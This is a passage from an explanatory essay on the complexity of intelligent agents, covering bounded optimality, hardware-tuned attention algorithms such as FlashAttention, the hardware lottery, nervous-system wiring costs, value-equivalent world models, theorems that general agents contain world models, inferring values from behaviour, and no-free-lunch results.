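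For larger sets of procedures, Russell and Subramanian give an algorithm that finds the best sequence, and its running time grows as the cube of the number of procedures. They tested their methods on a simulated mail sorter, in which a neural network reads the postcode on each letter and the next letter may arrive at any time. They assumed that larger networks are slower and more accurate, and had 40 networks to choose from. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network, with no extra computing power. Its advantage grew when letters arrived less regularly. The best program in this small example is therefore a list of fallbacks, and which networks are on it depends on the speed of the chip and how often letters arrive.

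### Ignoring constant factors in speed

If every new chip changes the best program, a theory of exact optima will consist mostly of special cases. Russell and Subramanian therefore proposed a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. Let $V^*(l, M, n)$ be the utility that program $l$ earns on machine $M$ in the worst environment of complexity $n$, and let $kM$ be the same machine made $k$ times faster. The program $l$ meets the standard if there are fixed numbers $k$ and $n_0$ such that

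$$V^*(l, kM, n) \ge V^*(l', M, n)$$

for every rival program $l'$ and every $n > n_0$. In other words, a faster machine is all the program needs to match any rival. For problems where only a correct answer counts, this amounts to comparing growth rates, as computer scientists do for matrix multiplication.

A single universal program can even meet this standard for every pattern of deadlines. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then for 4, 8 and so on. With the three procedures above, it does nothing, then runs quick twice, then careful. On a machine four times as fast, it first finishes quick after 0.5 seconds and finishes careful after 2.75. On the original machine, a program that runs quick and then medium finishes them after 2 and 7 seconds. The universal program on the faster machine therefore has a best result at least as good at every moment.

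With four times the speed, the universal program can always match the best procedure for a given deadline. Suppose that procedure takes $t$ seconds. The universal program will find something at least as good in a run planned for less than $2t$ seconds, and all the earlier runs together take less than another $2t$ seconds. The total is less than $4t$ seconds, so a machine four times as fast finishes within $t$ seconds.

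This gives a theory that doesn't depend on exact speeds or deadlines, much as changing the reference machine changes description length by at most a constant. But constants can matter a lot to a particular agent. On the original machine, the universal program is worth only 0.16, because the careful procedure would finish after 11 seconds. Russell and Subramanian wanted $k$ to be reasonably small, but their definition allows astronomical factors like those in the new 3-SAT algorithms.

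Legg and Hutter later rejected putting resource limits into the definition of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argued, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller. Pei Wang, an AI researcher who defines intelligence as working with insufficient knowledge and resources, replies in *Intelligence under restriction* that a limited system need not come to resemble an unlimited one as its resources grow. For example, an algorithm that takes three seconds usually gives its user nothing after two, so a system that faces unpredictable deadlines needs a different design. These positions are compatible, because the rat's brain size is irrelevant to a score for what it achieves but helps explain why it has the program it has.

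### Rewriting attention for each chip

Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network whose central operation is called attention. Attention lets each token in a text draw on information from the others. For each token the network calculates scores $s_j$ that measure how relevant the others are, and takes a weighted average of lists of numbers $v_j$ that represent them:

$$\text{output} = \frac{\sum_j e^{s_j} v_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

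A text of $N$ tokens has $N^2$ scores. Standard programs wrote all of these to the main memory of the graphics processor (GPU) and then read them back. On NVIDIA's A100 chip, main memory can transfer up to 2 terabytes a second. Small memories beside the processing units transfer about 19 terabytes a second, but each holds only 192 kilobytes.

*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) keeps the scores out of main memory. The program loads a block of data small enough for the fast memory, adds the block's contribution to the two sums in the formula, and moves on to the next block. Large scores would make the exponentials overflow, so the program subtracts the largest score so far from each score. When it finds a larger score, it multiplies both running sums by a correction factor. During training it needs the scores again, and recalculates them instead of storing them.

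On a medium-sized version of the language model GPT-2, this raised arithmetic from 66.6 to 75.2 billion operations but cut memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. Training a small GPT-2 took 2.7 days, compared with 9.5 days using a widely used earlier program, and the two models predicted text equally well. The program was changed to suit the hardware, but it still computed the same formula for attention.

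Dao and colleagues also proved how the benefit depends on the chip. If the fast memory holds $S$ numbers and each $v_j$ has $d$ entries, their program's accesses to main memory grow as $N^2 d^2 / S$, while the standard program's grow as $Nd + N^2$. They also showed that no exact method can improve on their growth rate for every $S$ between $d$ and $Nd$. The formula is short and includes the machine as a variable, as Kosoy would expect, but each machine still needs its own code.

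A change in implementation can also change what an agent can do. In a test called Path-X, a network must decide whether a path connects two points in a picture, which it receives as a sequence of about 16,000 pixels. Earlier transformers either ran out of memory or did no better than chance (50%). With FlashAttention, a transformer scored 61.4%.

Asymptotic bounded optimality assumes that a better machine is faster at everything, but real chips improve unevenly. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention-4*, adapted the algorithm to NVIDIA's B200, which multiplies matrices twice as fast per clock cycle as the older H100 but calculates exponentials no faster. The later B300 doubles the speed of exponentials too. For a typical block of work, their formulas give these times in clock cycles:

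| Chip | Matrix multiplication | Exponentials |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| B200 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| B300 | 1,024 | 512 |

On the B200, exponentials can therefore delay the rest of the computation. Zadouri and colleagues moved 10 to 25% of them to other circuits, which approximate the exponential with a cubic polynomial. After the results are rounded to the 16-bit numbers that the next step uses, the largest error is 0.390%, compared with 0.389% for the chip's exponential unit. The program also skips most of the correction factors and compensates in the final division.

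These changes made the calculation up to 1.3 times as fast as cuDNN 9.13, NVIDIA's own library at the time. Later versions of cuDNN adopted many of the same techniques and are now about as fast, according to the team's blog post, also called *FlashAttention-4*.

The polynomial trick was already unnecessary on the next chip, the B300. *Approximating Softmax in Pretrained LLMs* (2026) notes that FlashAttention-4's settings turn it off there. For the B200, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, instead approximated every exponential in one version of the calculation. Their program was 7.3% faster than FlashAttention-4 on average over 24 test cases, but 1.5% slower at calculating outputs when each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, as in most language models. They expect their approximation to help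 less on the B300.

All these versions calculate the same function, apart from rounding. Newer programs such as *FLAMIA* (2026) use 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers, and a 4-bit number can take only 16 values. This makes the calculation faster but coarser, so the hardware has begun to affect the function, although it is still recognisably a weighted average.

### The hardware lottery

The FlashAttention programs are designed on the assumption that attention is worth calculating. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that the available machines and software also influence which ideas researchers pursue. She says an idea wins the hardware lottery if it succeeds because it suits existing hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

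Her main example is deep learning. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, including backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust each connection in a network. But ordinary processors were badly suited to the large matrix multiplications these algorithms need, and most of the specialised AI computers built in that period were designed for programs that manipulate logical statements. Deep networks became practical in the 2000s, when researchers began to train them on GPUs, which had been developed for video games and animation.

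Hooker compares two projects that taught neural networks to recognise cats. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores, and a year later another team solved the same task with two cores and four GPUs. The idea also worked on ordinary processors, so the hardware mainly affected how much it cost to run. The two projects would be equivalent under a theory that ignores constant factors, but few researchers could have paid for 16,000 cores.

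The mathematics of backpropagation was the same in 1989 and 2012, but its performance relative to other programs that people could run had changed. Bounded optimality predicts changes of this kind. Hooker's argument also concerns the search for programs. Developing a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years, so manufacturers prefer to design for methods that already have customers. Capsule networks, for example, which were an attempt to help computers recognise rotated objects, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips designed for matrix multiplication.

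Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Capsule networks, for example, might have failed anyway. Algorithms can also influence hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can write algorithms for chips that don't exist yet, giving manufacturers a reason to build them. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for transformers could still hold back other approaches, such as text diffusion, that might prove better in the long run.

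The success of transformers at so many tasks is weaker evidence for the simple-algorithm picture than it might seem. Rival algorithms have mostly had to compete on chips that suit transformers, so their poor results may partly reflect the chips, and transformers may not be close to the one right algorithm.

### Energy and wiring in nervous systems

Nervous systems have physical limits too, because nerve fibres take up space and every signal uses energy. *Network architectures supporting learnability* describes how researchers compared the real arrangement of ganglia (clusters of nerve cells) in a nematode worm with 40 million alternatives. The real arrangement needed the least total length of connections.

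The rule "use as little wire as possible" is short and picks out one arrangement of the clusters from 40 million, which would otherwise take about 25 bits to specify. The rule explains where the clusters are, given what connects to what, but it doesn't explain why the circuit has those connections.

Short wires explain the macaque monkey's neural network less well than the worm's. The macaque's network looks more like one that minimises the number of steps a signal takes from one place to another, even if this requires longer fibres. *Trade-off between Multiple Constraints Enables Simultaneous Formation of Modules and Hubs* tries to explain both animals' networks with one principle. It rebuilds them by balancing wire length against the number of steps, with one adjustable number that sets the relative importance of the two. The rebuilt networks had groups of closely connected cells or areas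 similar to the real ones over a wide range of settings. Their most heavily connected points were close to the real ones, and partly coincided with them, over some settings.

Energy can also affect how nerve cells represent information. Johnson, Jones and Ratnam (2015), in *A minimum-error, energy-constrained neural encoder predicts an instantaneous spike-rate code*, start from a simple formula for the energy a nerve cell uses:

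$$E = b + kN_s$$

Here $b$ is the energy needed to keep the cell running, $k$ is the energy used by each electrical pulse, or spike, and $N_s$ is the number of spikes. If the cell has 100 units of energy, needs 40 to keep running and uses 2 per spike, it can fire 30 spikes. The best code is the one that lets the rest of the nervous system reconstruct the incoming signal most accurately from those 30. If each spike used half as much energy, the cell could fire 60, and its best code would probably be different, but the principle of minimizing error for a given amount of energy would be the same.

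Such explanations risk fitting too easily. *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding* points out that the optimal neural code depends on how we define its cost. If short wires fit the worm and short paths fit the monkey, a theorist can always look for a cost that makes a given brain optimal. Rebuilding the networks of two very different animals from the same two costs is better evidence than finding a separate cost for each, although the adjustable number still leaves some freedom.

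Animals also differ from computers because their hardware isn't fixed in advance. A single spike in the squid's giant axon, an unusually thick nerve fibre, uses orders of magnitude more energy than one in a typical cell of the mammalian cortex. *Information and Efficiency in the Nervous System* explains that the axon uses this extra energy to carry signals quickly. Evolution changed the fibre along with the circuits that use it. To apply bounded optimality to a squid, we would have to maximise over machines as well as programs, and subtract a penalty for the resources needed to grow and feed each machine. The formula would still fit on one line, but applying it would require working out which nervous systems the squid's ancestors could have evolved.

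## Values: how far goals shape the rest of a mind

A goal can be very complicated without making the rest of a mind complicated. With unlimited computing power, a programmer could build an agent from three parts: a prior $\zeta$ over possible worlds, a utility function $U$, and a maximiser that goes through every possible plan and picks the one with the highest expected utility. If a program can compute the prior and the agent's life has a fixed length, the resulting policy $\pi$ satisfies

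$$K(\pi) \le K(U) + K(\zeta) + c$$

where $c$ is the length of the maximiser, which is the same code for every goal. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe winning at chess and a billion bits to describe a good society. An agent that wants the good society is then about a billion bits longer than one that wants to win at chess, and the whole difference is in $U$. To turn one agent into the other, the programmer would replace $U$ and leave everything else alone.

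No real machine can go through every plan, so a limited agent has to store conclusions that the ideal agent would work out each time. Its goal affects which conclusions are worth storing. Someone who wants to win at chess may memorise strong openings, while someone who wants to lose as fast as possible needs different ones, although both play by the same rules.

### Two people on one coast

Knowledge of the world depends on goals in a similar way. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, many agents build a model that predicts the next state of the world and the next reward. Programmers usually train such a model to predict as accurately as it can. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argued that an agent with limited capacity should instead learn a model that is accurate about whatever its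 planning will use. An agent that plans by estimating values repeatedly calculates

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r + \gamma\, v(s')\,]$$

Here $r$ is the next reward, $s'$ is the next state, $v(s')$ measures how good that state is, and $\gamma$ is the discount applied to future value. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and functions $v$ if this calculation gives the same result with either model in every state.

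Suppose two people live on the same coast. One gathers shellfish, which requires the tide to be out, and the other photographs stars, which requires a clear sky. Each must set off an hour ahead. Making a trip subtracts 0.5 from a person's utility, and succeeding adds 1.

| Conditions now | Chance of success in an hour | Value of the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Gatherer: tide out | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Gatherer: tide in | 0.3 | −0.2 |
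| Photographer: sky clear | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Photographer: sky cloudy | 0.2 | −0.3 |

The gatherer should go when the tide is out, and the photographer should go when the sky is clear. A model in which the sky is always cloudy would work perfectly for the gatherer, but a photographer who used it would never go. Each of them needs only two probabilities, while a full model needs 24. The full model has four states (tide in or out, sky clear or cloudy) and two actions (go or stay), and each of the eight combinations of state and action needs three probabilities, because the fourth follows from the others.

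Someone with more varied interests needs more of the table's 24 numbers. Each new function $v$ whose expected value the model must get right adds one equation for each of the eight combinations, so three sufficiently different functions determine the whole table. Grimm and colleagues proved more generally that adding policies and functions shrinks the set of adequate models until only the true one is left.

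A later paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), considers only functions that give the actual long-run reward of some policy. Many different models then remain adequate even if the agent considers every policy, and planning with any of them leads to an optimal policy. Such a model can be completely wrong about things that never affect the reward, as the gatherer's model is about the sky.

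This freedom is useful when capacity is limited. In 2020, Grimm and colleagues tested models of restricted size on small tasks such as catching a falling object and balancing a pole on a cart. Value-equivalent models generally led to better policies than models trained for accuracy. In *Deciding What to Model*, Arumugam (2022) added a guarantee for agents that learn a compressed model of a world too complex for them, covering either the simplest model that performs well enough or the best model that fits the agent's capacity. A fairly short theory can therefore describe how a goal and a memory limit together determine what an agent should know, even though that knowledge may be extensive.

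Specialised knowledge is harder to reuse. Grimm and colleagues argued that value equivalence helps explain the success of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and video games. But *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) found that the program's model was poor at evaluating policies it had not encountered in training. MuZero avoids much of this problem because its search favours actions for which the model is more accurate. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) also showed that the usual version of MuZero's training method doesn't always find the correct model or the correct values. MuZero's knowledge therefore depends on its training method and the actions it tends to take, as well as on its goal.

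### What an agent with many goals must know

The gatherer and the photographer can ignore half of their world because each has only one goal. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent can pursue any of a large set of goals, its policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model of its world.

The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe. The probabilities of moving between states never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal of up to $n$ steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent works inside or how it was trained.

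To see how the proof works, imagine a robot in a building where a lift button works 80% of the time. We tell the robot to press the button ten times, and its goal is to win a bet, placed beforehand, on whether the button will work at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times. The button has a 32% chance of working at most seven times and a 62% chance of working at most eight times, so a good agent will bet on "more" when $k$ is seven and on "at most" when $k$ is eight. By varying $k$ and watching where the robot switches its bet, we learn that the button works about eight times in ten, without looking inside the robot or pressing the button ourselves.

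An imperfect agent may choose the wrong bet when the two sides are almost equally likely, which blurs the estimate. If $P$ is the true probability of some transition and $\hat P$ is the estimate, Richens and colleagues proved that

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.8$, $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.06. If $\delta$ is 0.5, so that the agent may succeed only half as often as the best possible agent, the limit rises only to 0.08. Longer goals require a more accurate model.

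The theorem does not extend to agents that care only about the result of their next action. Such an agent does not need a model, and Richens and colleagues proved that nothing about the probabilities can be recovered from its policy. Agents with longer goals can still make errors about rare events that are large relative to the events' true probabilities. For an event that happens once in a thousand attempts, the formula with $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$ allows an error of about 0.0047, nearly five times the true probability. The theorem also shows only that the policy contains information about the probabilities, and the agent may not use it to plan.

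It also requires a very capable agent. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, studied a common type of agent, whose action depends only on the goal and the current state. They proved that no imperfect agent of this type can keep any fixed $\delta$ below one for goals of every length. Small shortfalls multiply across stages, so an agent that does 1% worse than the best at each of 100 stages will complete the whole sequence only 37% as often. Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition. If the agent does well on those goals, its policy gives an accurate estimate for that part of the world, even if the agent is completely wrong about other parts.

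Complete failure at some goals may not matter much in practice. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. The theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents, because each failed completely at some goals, but the researchers still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, has since proved a version that needs only good average performance and allows agents to act at random. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) also provides some evidence from a simulated robot arm trained to reach just four goals, where agents that were better at reaching their goals tended to have more accurate implicit models.

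Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that can't see everything and proved that it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because the test goals refer to the real states. After its first choice, the agent can succeed by moving at random until the required events have happened, and it may never know that it has succeeded. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to what the agent observes, a blind agent would need to know nothing about the world behind its observations. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

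How much we can learn about a world from an agent's policy depends heavily on how many goals the agent has. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calculates this amount for the best policy for a single reward function. If we start with no idea which world it is, we learn exactly $n \log_2 m$ bits, where $n$ is now the number of states and $m$ is the number of actions. For a world with 20 states and five actions, this is about 46 bits, while a full model of that world has 1,900 independent probabilities. The amount is the same for any reward function that does not treat all states alike, but what we learn depends on the goal.

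So an agent with one goal can have a narrow model shaped by its values, while an agent that can pursue almost any goal needs much the same model as any other such agent. Where a real mind falls between the two depends partly on how many intermediate goals its final goal creates. If the photographer pays for equipment by selling shellfish, the tide matters to the photographer too. Ambitious goals in a complicated world probably create many intermediate goals, which would make the knowledge of capable agents more alike than their values. But the overlap covers only what their tasks require. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish situations that its goals never test.

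### Drives and learning in the brain

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, thinks that human brains keep values and learning partly separate. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and cerebellum, makes up most of the brain. It starts with almost no useful knowledge and learns from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate circuits for things like hunger, pain, fear and some social instincts. It triggers reflexes and sends the signals that train the learning subsystem.

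This resembles an agent with a general maximiser and a separate utility function. But a utility function can assign a number to any outcome, while the steering subsystem has no innate concept of a pension or a reputation. It can respond to simpler things, such as a sweet taste or a sudden noise, and the learning subsystem has to learn which of its own ideas lead to these responses. If Byrnes is right, an adult's wish for a secure pension is partly innate and partly learned, and neither subsystem alone specifies it.

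His division also suggests how values could shape the rest of a mind as it grows up. Imagine two newborns with identical learning subsystems, one of whom enjoys company much more than the other. The sociable child will probably spend more time with people and learn more about their moods. Swapping their drives at birth would roughly swap their futures, but if we swapped the drives thirty years later, each adult would still have knowledge and habits that suited the old ones.

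### Contradictory preferences

In a 2018 essay, Ngo doubted that people have coherent values at all. Ngo questioned the belief that contradictory preferences are a serious fault even when they cause no obvious harm, and also doubted that people reflecting on their values under ideal conditions would reach an answer that did not depend much on arbitrary details.

Suppose someone prefers Rome to Paris, Athens to Rome, and Paris to Athens. We can't assign a number to each city so that the preferred city always has the higher number, but we can assign numbers to entire travel histories and give the highest to the one in which this person keeps moving from Paris to Rome to Athens and back to Paris. A utility function over whole histories exists for any behaviour, so we should ask whether a short one fits.

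*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* proposes a measure of how far an agent's goals shape its behaviour. It defines an agent's telos, up to a constant, as the complexity of its behaviour minus the complexity of the simplest utility function that the behaviour maximises. A machine that turns everything into paperclips would have a very high telos, because it would use complex methods to overcome obstacles to a simple goal. A pocket calculator has almost none, because the shortest description of its "goal" is to give the answers it gives. The essay puts people in between, because a description of their goals may not be much shorter than a list of the habits that evolution gave them.

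The definition handles mistakes badly because it requires behaviour to be exactly optimal. If a chess player blunders, the utility function has to reward the blunder. Kosoy's reply to Ngo avoids this by listing values and design flaws as separate sources of complexity, and by allowing values to be more general than a utility function. On her account, someone whose preferences are sometimes circular can still have goals. But we then need a way to tell which parts of the person's behaviour come from their values and which come from design flaws.

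### Telling goals from mistakes

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour alone can't settle this, even with the help of Occam's razor. They describe an agent as a reward function $R$, which represents what it wants, and a planner $p$, which turns that into a policy:

$$\pi = p(R)$$

We observe only $\pi$. When a chess player loses a queen for nothing, the natural explanation is that the player wanted to win and made a mistake. But other pairs of planner and reward fit the same moves:

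- a perfect planner that wanted to make exactly these moves;
- a planner that always does the worst thing for its goal, and whose goal is the opposite of making these moves;
- a planner that makes these moves whatever its goal is, and has no goal.

No explanation can be much simpler than one in which the planner ignores its goal. That planner needs only a copy of $\pi$ and a few extra bits. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to produce $\pi$, so it can be shorter than $\pi$ by at most a constant. The natural explanation may well be longer, because it also has to specify which moves were mistakes. Even if we find a sensible pair, we can reverse both the goal and the planner's attitude to it and get the same behaviour with only a few more bits.

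Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that inferring people's values from their behaviour requires further assumptions about how they think or what they want. Most of us make such assumptions without noticing, for example when we take a chess player's groan after losing a queen as a sign of regret. A program given only behavioural data would have to explain the groan like any other action.

Kosoy's measure of goal-directed intelligence, which penalises contrived utility functions, adds an assumption of this kind. A player who sometimes blunders can still score well for the goal of winning, as long as no simple program could match the player's results.

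Kosoy conjectured that sufficiently intelligent agents have well-defined goals in this sense: if a policy scores high enough for two different pairs of prior and utility function, the best policy for one pair is nearly the best for the other. She presented this as a contrast to Armstrong's view, but later thought her formal statement was probably false and that a different version might be true. One commenter objected that even a true version would not be enough to identify an agent's utility function, because two different utility functions can have the same best policy. Kosoy answered that someone who wants to help an agent doesn't need to know its utility function, only how to act in a way that serves it.

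She hoped to go further by treating an agent's observed behaviour as the best it can do with limited computing power, and then working out what would best serve its goals if it had more. For people, this works only if there is one answer. Ngo doubted that there is, because there may be several reasonable ways to make a person with contradictory preferences more intelligent, and the resulting minds might want different things.

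## Environments: what an agent gains by assuming a particular world

No learner can beat guesswork in every possible world, so an agent that does well must rely on some assumption about its world. Researchers call this the agent's inductive bias, because it leads the agent to prefer some explanations over others that fit the data equally well. Kosoy listed the environment as a source of complexity, but it adds much only if the assumption has to be detailed. "Prefer simple explanations" fits on one line, while a guide to every habitat where an animal might live would fill many books.

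### Eight possible worlds

Suppose a forager comes across red, blue and black berries. All berries of one colour are either edible or poisonous, which makes eight possible worlds. The forager has tested the red and blue berries and has to guess about the black ones. One rule is to guess that black berries are like blue ones:

| Red | Blue | Black | Guess for black | Correct? | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
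| edible | edible | edible | edible | yes | 4 |
| edible | edible | poisonous | edible | no | 1 |
| edible | poisonous | edible | poisonous | no | 1 |
| edible | poisonous | poisonous | poisonous | yes | 1 |
| poisonous | edible | edible | edible | yes | 1 |
| poisonous | edible | poisonous | edible | no | 1 |
| poisonous | poisonous | edible | poisonous | no | 1 |
| poisonous | poisonous | poisonous | poisonous | yes | 4 |

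If we ignore the weights and treat all eight worlds as equally likely, every rule, including this one, is right half the time. The tests always leave two worlds that differ only in the black berries, and any guess is right in one of them and wrong in the other. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that the same holds for yes-or-no problems of any size. Averaged over all possible problems, every learner is right about exactly half of the cases it hasn't seen. Researchers call this and several similar results no-free-lunch theorems.

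Treating all worlds as equally likely is an extreme assumption, though it may sound neutral. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a sequence of a million 1s. If all sequences are equally likely, the next number is as likely to be 0 as 1, so the million observations don't help us predict it.

Suppose the two worlds where all berries are alike have descriptions two bits shorter than the other six. Each extra bit halves a world's weight in Solomonoff's scheme, so these two each get four times the weight of any other world (last column). The forager's rule is then correct in worlds with a combined weight of 10 out of 14, so it scores 71%, while the opposite rule scores 29%. The forager's rule has this advantage only if simple worlds really are more common. If each of the six mixed worlds had a weight of four and each of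 the two uniform worlds had a weight of one, it would score 38%.

### Equal weights for environments that respond

The Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence gives more weight to simple environments. In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard (2008) analyzed a finite version of the measure without that preference. In this version, an environment is a machine with a limited number of states, and each action moves it to another state and produces an observation and a reward. Hibbard gave equal weight to all machines with the same number of states, leaving out those that can ever return to an earlier state. Every agent then has the same intelligence score, equal to the average of the possible rewards, which is one half if rewards are either 0 or 1.

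The proof pairs machines that differ only in the reward for one pull. For example, pulling the left lever in state 5 gives a reward of 1 in one machine and 0 in the other. An agent sees the same things in both machines until it reaches state 5, so it is equally likely to get there and pull the left lever in either. That pull is therefore as likely to give 1 as 0. The proof depends on the ban on returning to earlier states, because otherwise an agent could go back to a lever that had given a reward and pull it again.

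Hibbard notes that the physical universe never returns to exactly the same state either, because of the second law of thermodynamics. People can learn anyway, because new situations resemble old ones. A useful measure of intelligence therefore has to give more weight to environments where similar actions in similar situations have similar results. Hibbard suggests defining environments by programs in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, since short programs of this kind tend to produce similar outputs from similar inputs.

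That restriction is not very narrow. Hibbard was less sure that the simplest environments should count most. Solomonoff's theory favors short programs as answers, but an intelligence test uses programs as questions, and longer programs arguably make better questions.

### When one mistake is final

Favouring simple worlds raises an agent's average score over many worlds, but the agent lives in only one. Suppose the forager is starving and must immediately eat either red or blue berries, and one colour is fatal. The world where red kills and the world where blue kills have equally short descriptions, so Occam's razor gives no reason to favour either. A forager who eats red with probability $p$ dies with probability $p$ in the first world and $1-p$ in the second. At least one of these probabilities is a half or more, so no rule can guarantee better than even odds of survival in both worlds.

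Kosoy calls such irreversible situations traps, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* uses a pair of worlds like these to show why traps matter for learning. Theorists usually measure an agent's loss against someone who knew the true world from the start, and require the average loss to shrink towards zero in every world of the class as the agent's life gets longer. If the bad berries only make the forager ill for a day, it can learn the difference from one mistake and loses at most one day out of 1,000. If they are fatal, the forager loses all the days that would have followed. No agent, however intelligent, can meet the requirement for a class that contains both fatal worlds.

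The usual solution is to assume that an agent can always get from any state to any other. This is false in a world with cliffs, where an agent may not be able to undo a fall. Without this assumption, just approximating the policy with the best average result is NP-hard, even when only a small number of worlds are possible.

Kosoy has suggested a weaker condition, which allows a world to contain traps if agents can learn enough to recognise each one before they reach it. Children don't have to jump off a cliff to find out what happens, because adults already know. People also know enough about bombs to avoid a nuclear war without first having one. But she acknowledged that this condition is hard to state without simply assuming that the world is learnable.

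### How far real data can be compressed

Goldblum and colleagues argue that a flexible model with a preference for simplicity is enough for a very wide range of real problems. They start from the fact that anyone with a good predictor can use it to compress data.

Suppose we have a list of a million yes-or-no labels, such as whether each of a million flights was late, and a program that predicts each label with 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. We can store the list as the program plus a record of its errors, and the record takes about 469,000 bits. If the labels were coin tosses, almost certainly no description of the list would be much shorter than a million bits. The program would then need about 531,000 bits, so it could only have become so accurate by storing a large part of the answers. A much shorter program with the same accuracy shows that the labels have a pattern. Goldblum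 and colleagues used this reasoning to prove a no-free-lunch theorem in which learning fails because random data are incompressible.

Real data are very different. Goldblum and colleagues used bzip2, an ordinary file-compression program, to compress a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, compared with 837 megabytes after random shuffling. Speech recordings shrank less, to 8.36 gigabytes in the original order and 9.69 gigabytes when shuffled. Trained networks also compressed the labels of picture collections and of most of the tables they tried, even counting the bits needed to store the network.

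These figures rule out the equal weights in Wolpert's theorem, but hardly anyone believed in those. They don't yet show that one learner can handle everything, because the regularities of English spelling may have nothing in common with those of flight delays. In a more informative experiment, Goldblum and colleagues turned each row of data tables on subjects such as airline delays and clicks into a small picture, with one pixel per entry, and trained computer vision networks on the pictures. Such networks are built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, which is false for a table. The networks still predicted well, and a formula based on how far each trained network could be compressed accounted for most of their success.

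Some networks are biased toward simple patterns even before training. Goldblum and colleagues generated a million sequences of ten binary digits with untrained copies of GPT-2, and repetitive sequences such as 0101010101 came up far more often than irregular ones. Training strengthened this bias.

The preference still depends on what a network can compute. Transformers can do only a limited amount of computation on each input, and Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that this keeps them from running many short algorithms that would generalise well. A pattern with a short description can therefore be hard for a transformer to learn.

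A general learner could also consist of many specialised ones. Goldblum and colleagues imagine an engineer who tries 100 million models on 20,000 test examples and keeps the best. With more than 99% probability, that model's error rate on new data will be within 3.4 percentage points of its test error rate. This many examples is enough because picking one model out of 100 million takes only about 27 bits. Choosing the right specialist therefore takes little data, although running them all would be impractical. If the specialists had little in common, a program that contained them all would be extremely long, even though the principle for choosing among them is short.

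### Desert ants and famous cities

The pluralists described by Oldenburg and colleagues cite desert ants as evidence that good methods belong to particular places. A desert ant searching for food may wander in all directions, but it can walk straight back to its nest by path integration. It keeps track of how far it has gone and in which direction, and combines these measurements into a single route home:

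$$\text{way home} = -\sum_i d_i\,(\cos\theta_i,\ \sin\theta_i)$$

Here $d_i$ is the length of the $i$-th stretch of the journey and $\theta_i$ is its direction. If the ant walks 30 metres east and then 40 metres north, its nest is 50 metres away, and it should go 40 metres south for every 30 metres west.

The method suits open ground with few landmarks. In a forest, trees would block the direct route, and an ant could correct its errors by recognising places. Oldenburg and colleagues think this leaves realists with a dilemma: either there is no universally best method, or the best method depends on the setting. A realist can accept the second option, because the formula for bounded optimality already includes the environment class.

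The ant is also a poor example of complexity, because its method needs only two running totals, one for east and west and one for north and south. This is much simpler than a program that could learn to navigate anywhere, so assuming a particular environment can make an agent simpler. Complexity builds up when an animal needs many such methods or has to store many facts about its surroundings. For example, Clark's nutcracker, a bird that hides food, remembers thousands of places where it has left seeds.

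People use specialised methods too. Oldenburg and colleagues link pluralism to the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's work on ecological rationality, which judges a rule of thumb by how well it fits the environment where people use it. A well-known rule for guessing which of two cities is larger is to pick the one you have heard of, if you have heard of only one.

Suppose a quiz asks which city is larger in each of the 190 possible pairs of 20 cities. When someone has heard of only one city in a pair, that city is larger 80% of the time. When they have heard of both, their other knowledge gives the right answer 60% of the time. A player who has heard of all 20 cities will score 60%. A player who has heard of only ten can choose the city they recognize in 100 pairs, use other knowledge for 45, and toss a coin for the remaining 45. This player will score 68% despite knowing less.

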